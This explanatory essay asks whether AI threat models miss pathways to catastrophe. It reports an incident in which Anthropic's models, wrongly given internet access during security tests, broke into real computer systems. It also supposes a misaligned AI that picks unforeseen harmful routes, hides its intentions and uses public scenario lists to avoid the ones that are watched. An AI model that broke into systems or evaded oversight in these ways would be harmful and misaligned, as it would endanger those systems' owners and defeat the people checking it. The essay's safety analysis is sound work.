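Tests designed around a list of pathways can miss a danger that isn't on the list. A company might show that its model can't escape, sabotage research or poison training data, and still suffer a catastrophe by some other route. Anthropic claims in its report that its threat modeling is "sufficient", and this may be the hardest claim in the report to support.

Reviewers have already found gaps of this kind. An Anthropic report from February 2026 considered what might happen if AI fully automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that the report's argument missed a route in which AI greatly speeds up research before automating all of it.

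A search for evidence can be too narrow as well. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 records of tests where it thought a model could have had internet access, and found three break-ins. Weeks later, while preparing records for METR, it came across more records that the search should have included, and found a fourth break-in in them.

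The problem is worse if the AI chooses its route. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI might prefer harmful actions that people haven't imagined, because people won't be ready for them. The missing pathways would then be more dangerous than a random sample of all pathways. Publishing the list could help the AI avoid the pathways on it, so the researchers suggest keeping some scenarios private.

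Defenders of threat modeling rightly reply that different pathways share many steps. A burglar alarm that detects movement in the hall works however the burglar got in. An AI would probably have to hide its intentions on almost any route to catastrophe, and on many it would also need money or computing power. Tests for these steps can catch a plan that nobody predicted. Anthropic's general claims about hidden abilities and hidden misalignment concern shared steps like these, and its report on Opus 4.6 also had a section on "other pathways".

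Developers can also search more widely. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is fairly good evidence that the company hadn't missed another break-in of that type, but much weaker evidence about harms that leave no sign of internet access.

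A method biologists use to count fish can also give a rough estimate of how many pathways a list leaves out. Suppose two teams work separately, one listing 20 pathways and the other 15, with ten on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's pathways, so its 15 are probably about half of all pathways, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have listed 25 between them, so about five are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because two teams tend to overlook the same things, and neither can list a pathway that depends on science nobody knows.

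Because threat models can miss pathways to harm, Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. The estimate is a lower bound only if the modelers haven't overestimated the risk from the pathways they listed. A lower bound can be enough for a government deciding what to prepare for, since a measure justified by the known pathways is no less useful when somebody discovers another. A company that wants to show its AI model is safe needs an upper bound, so it has to give some reason to think the missing pathways add little risk.
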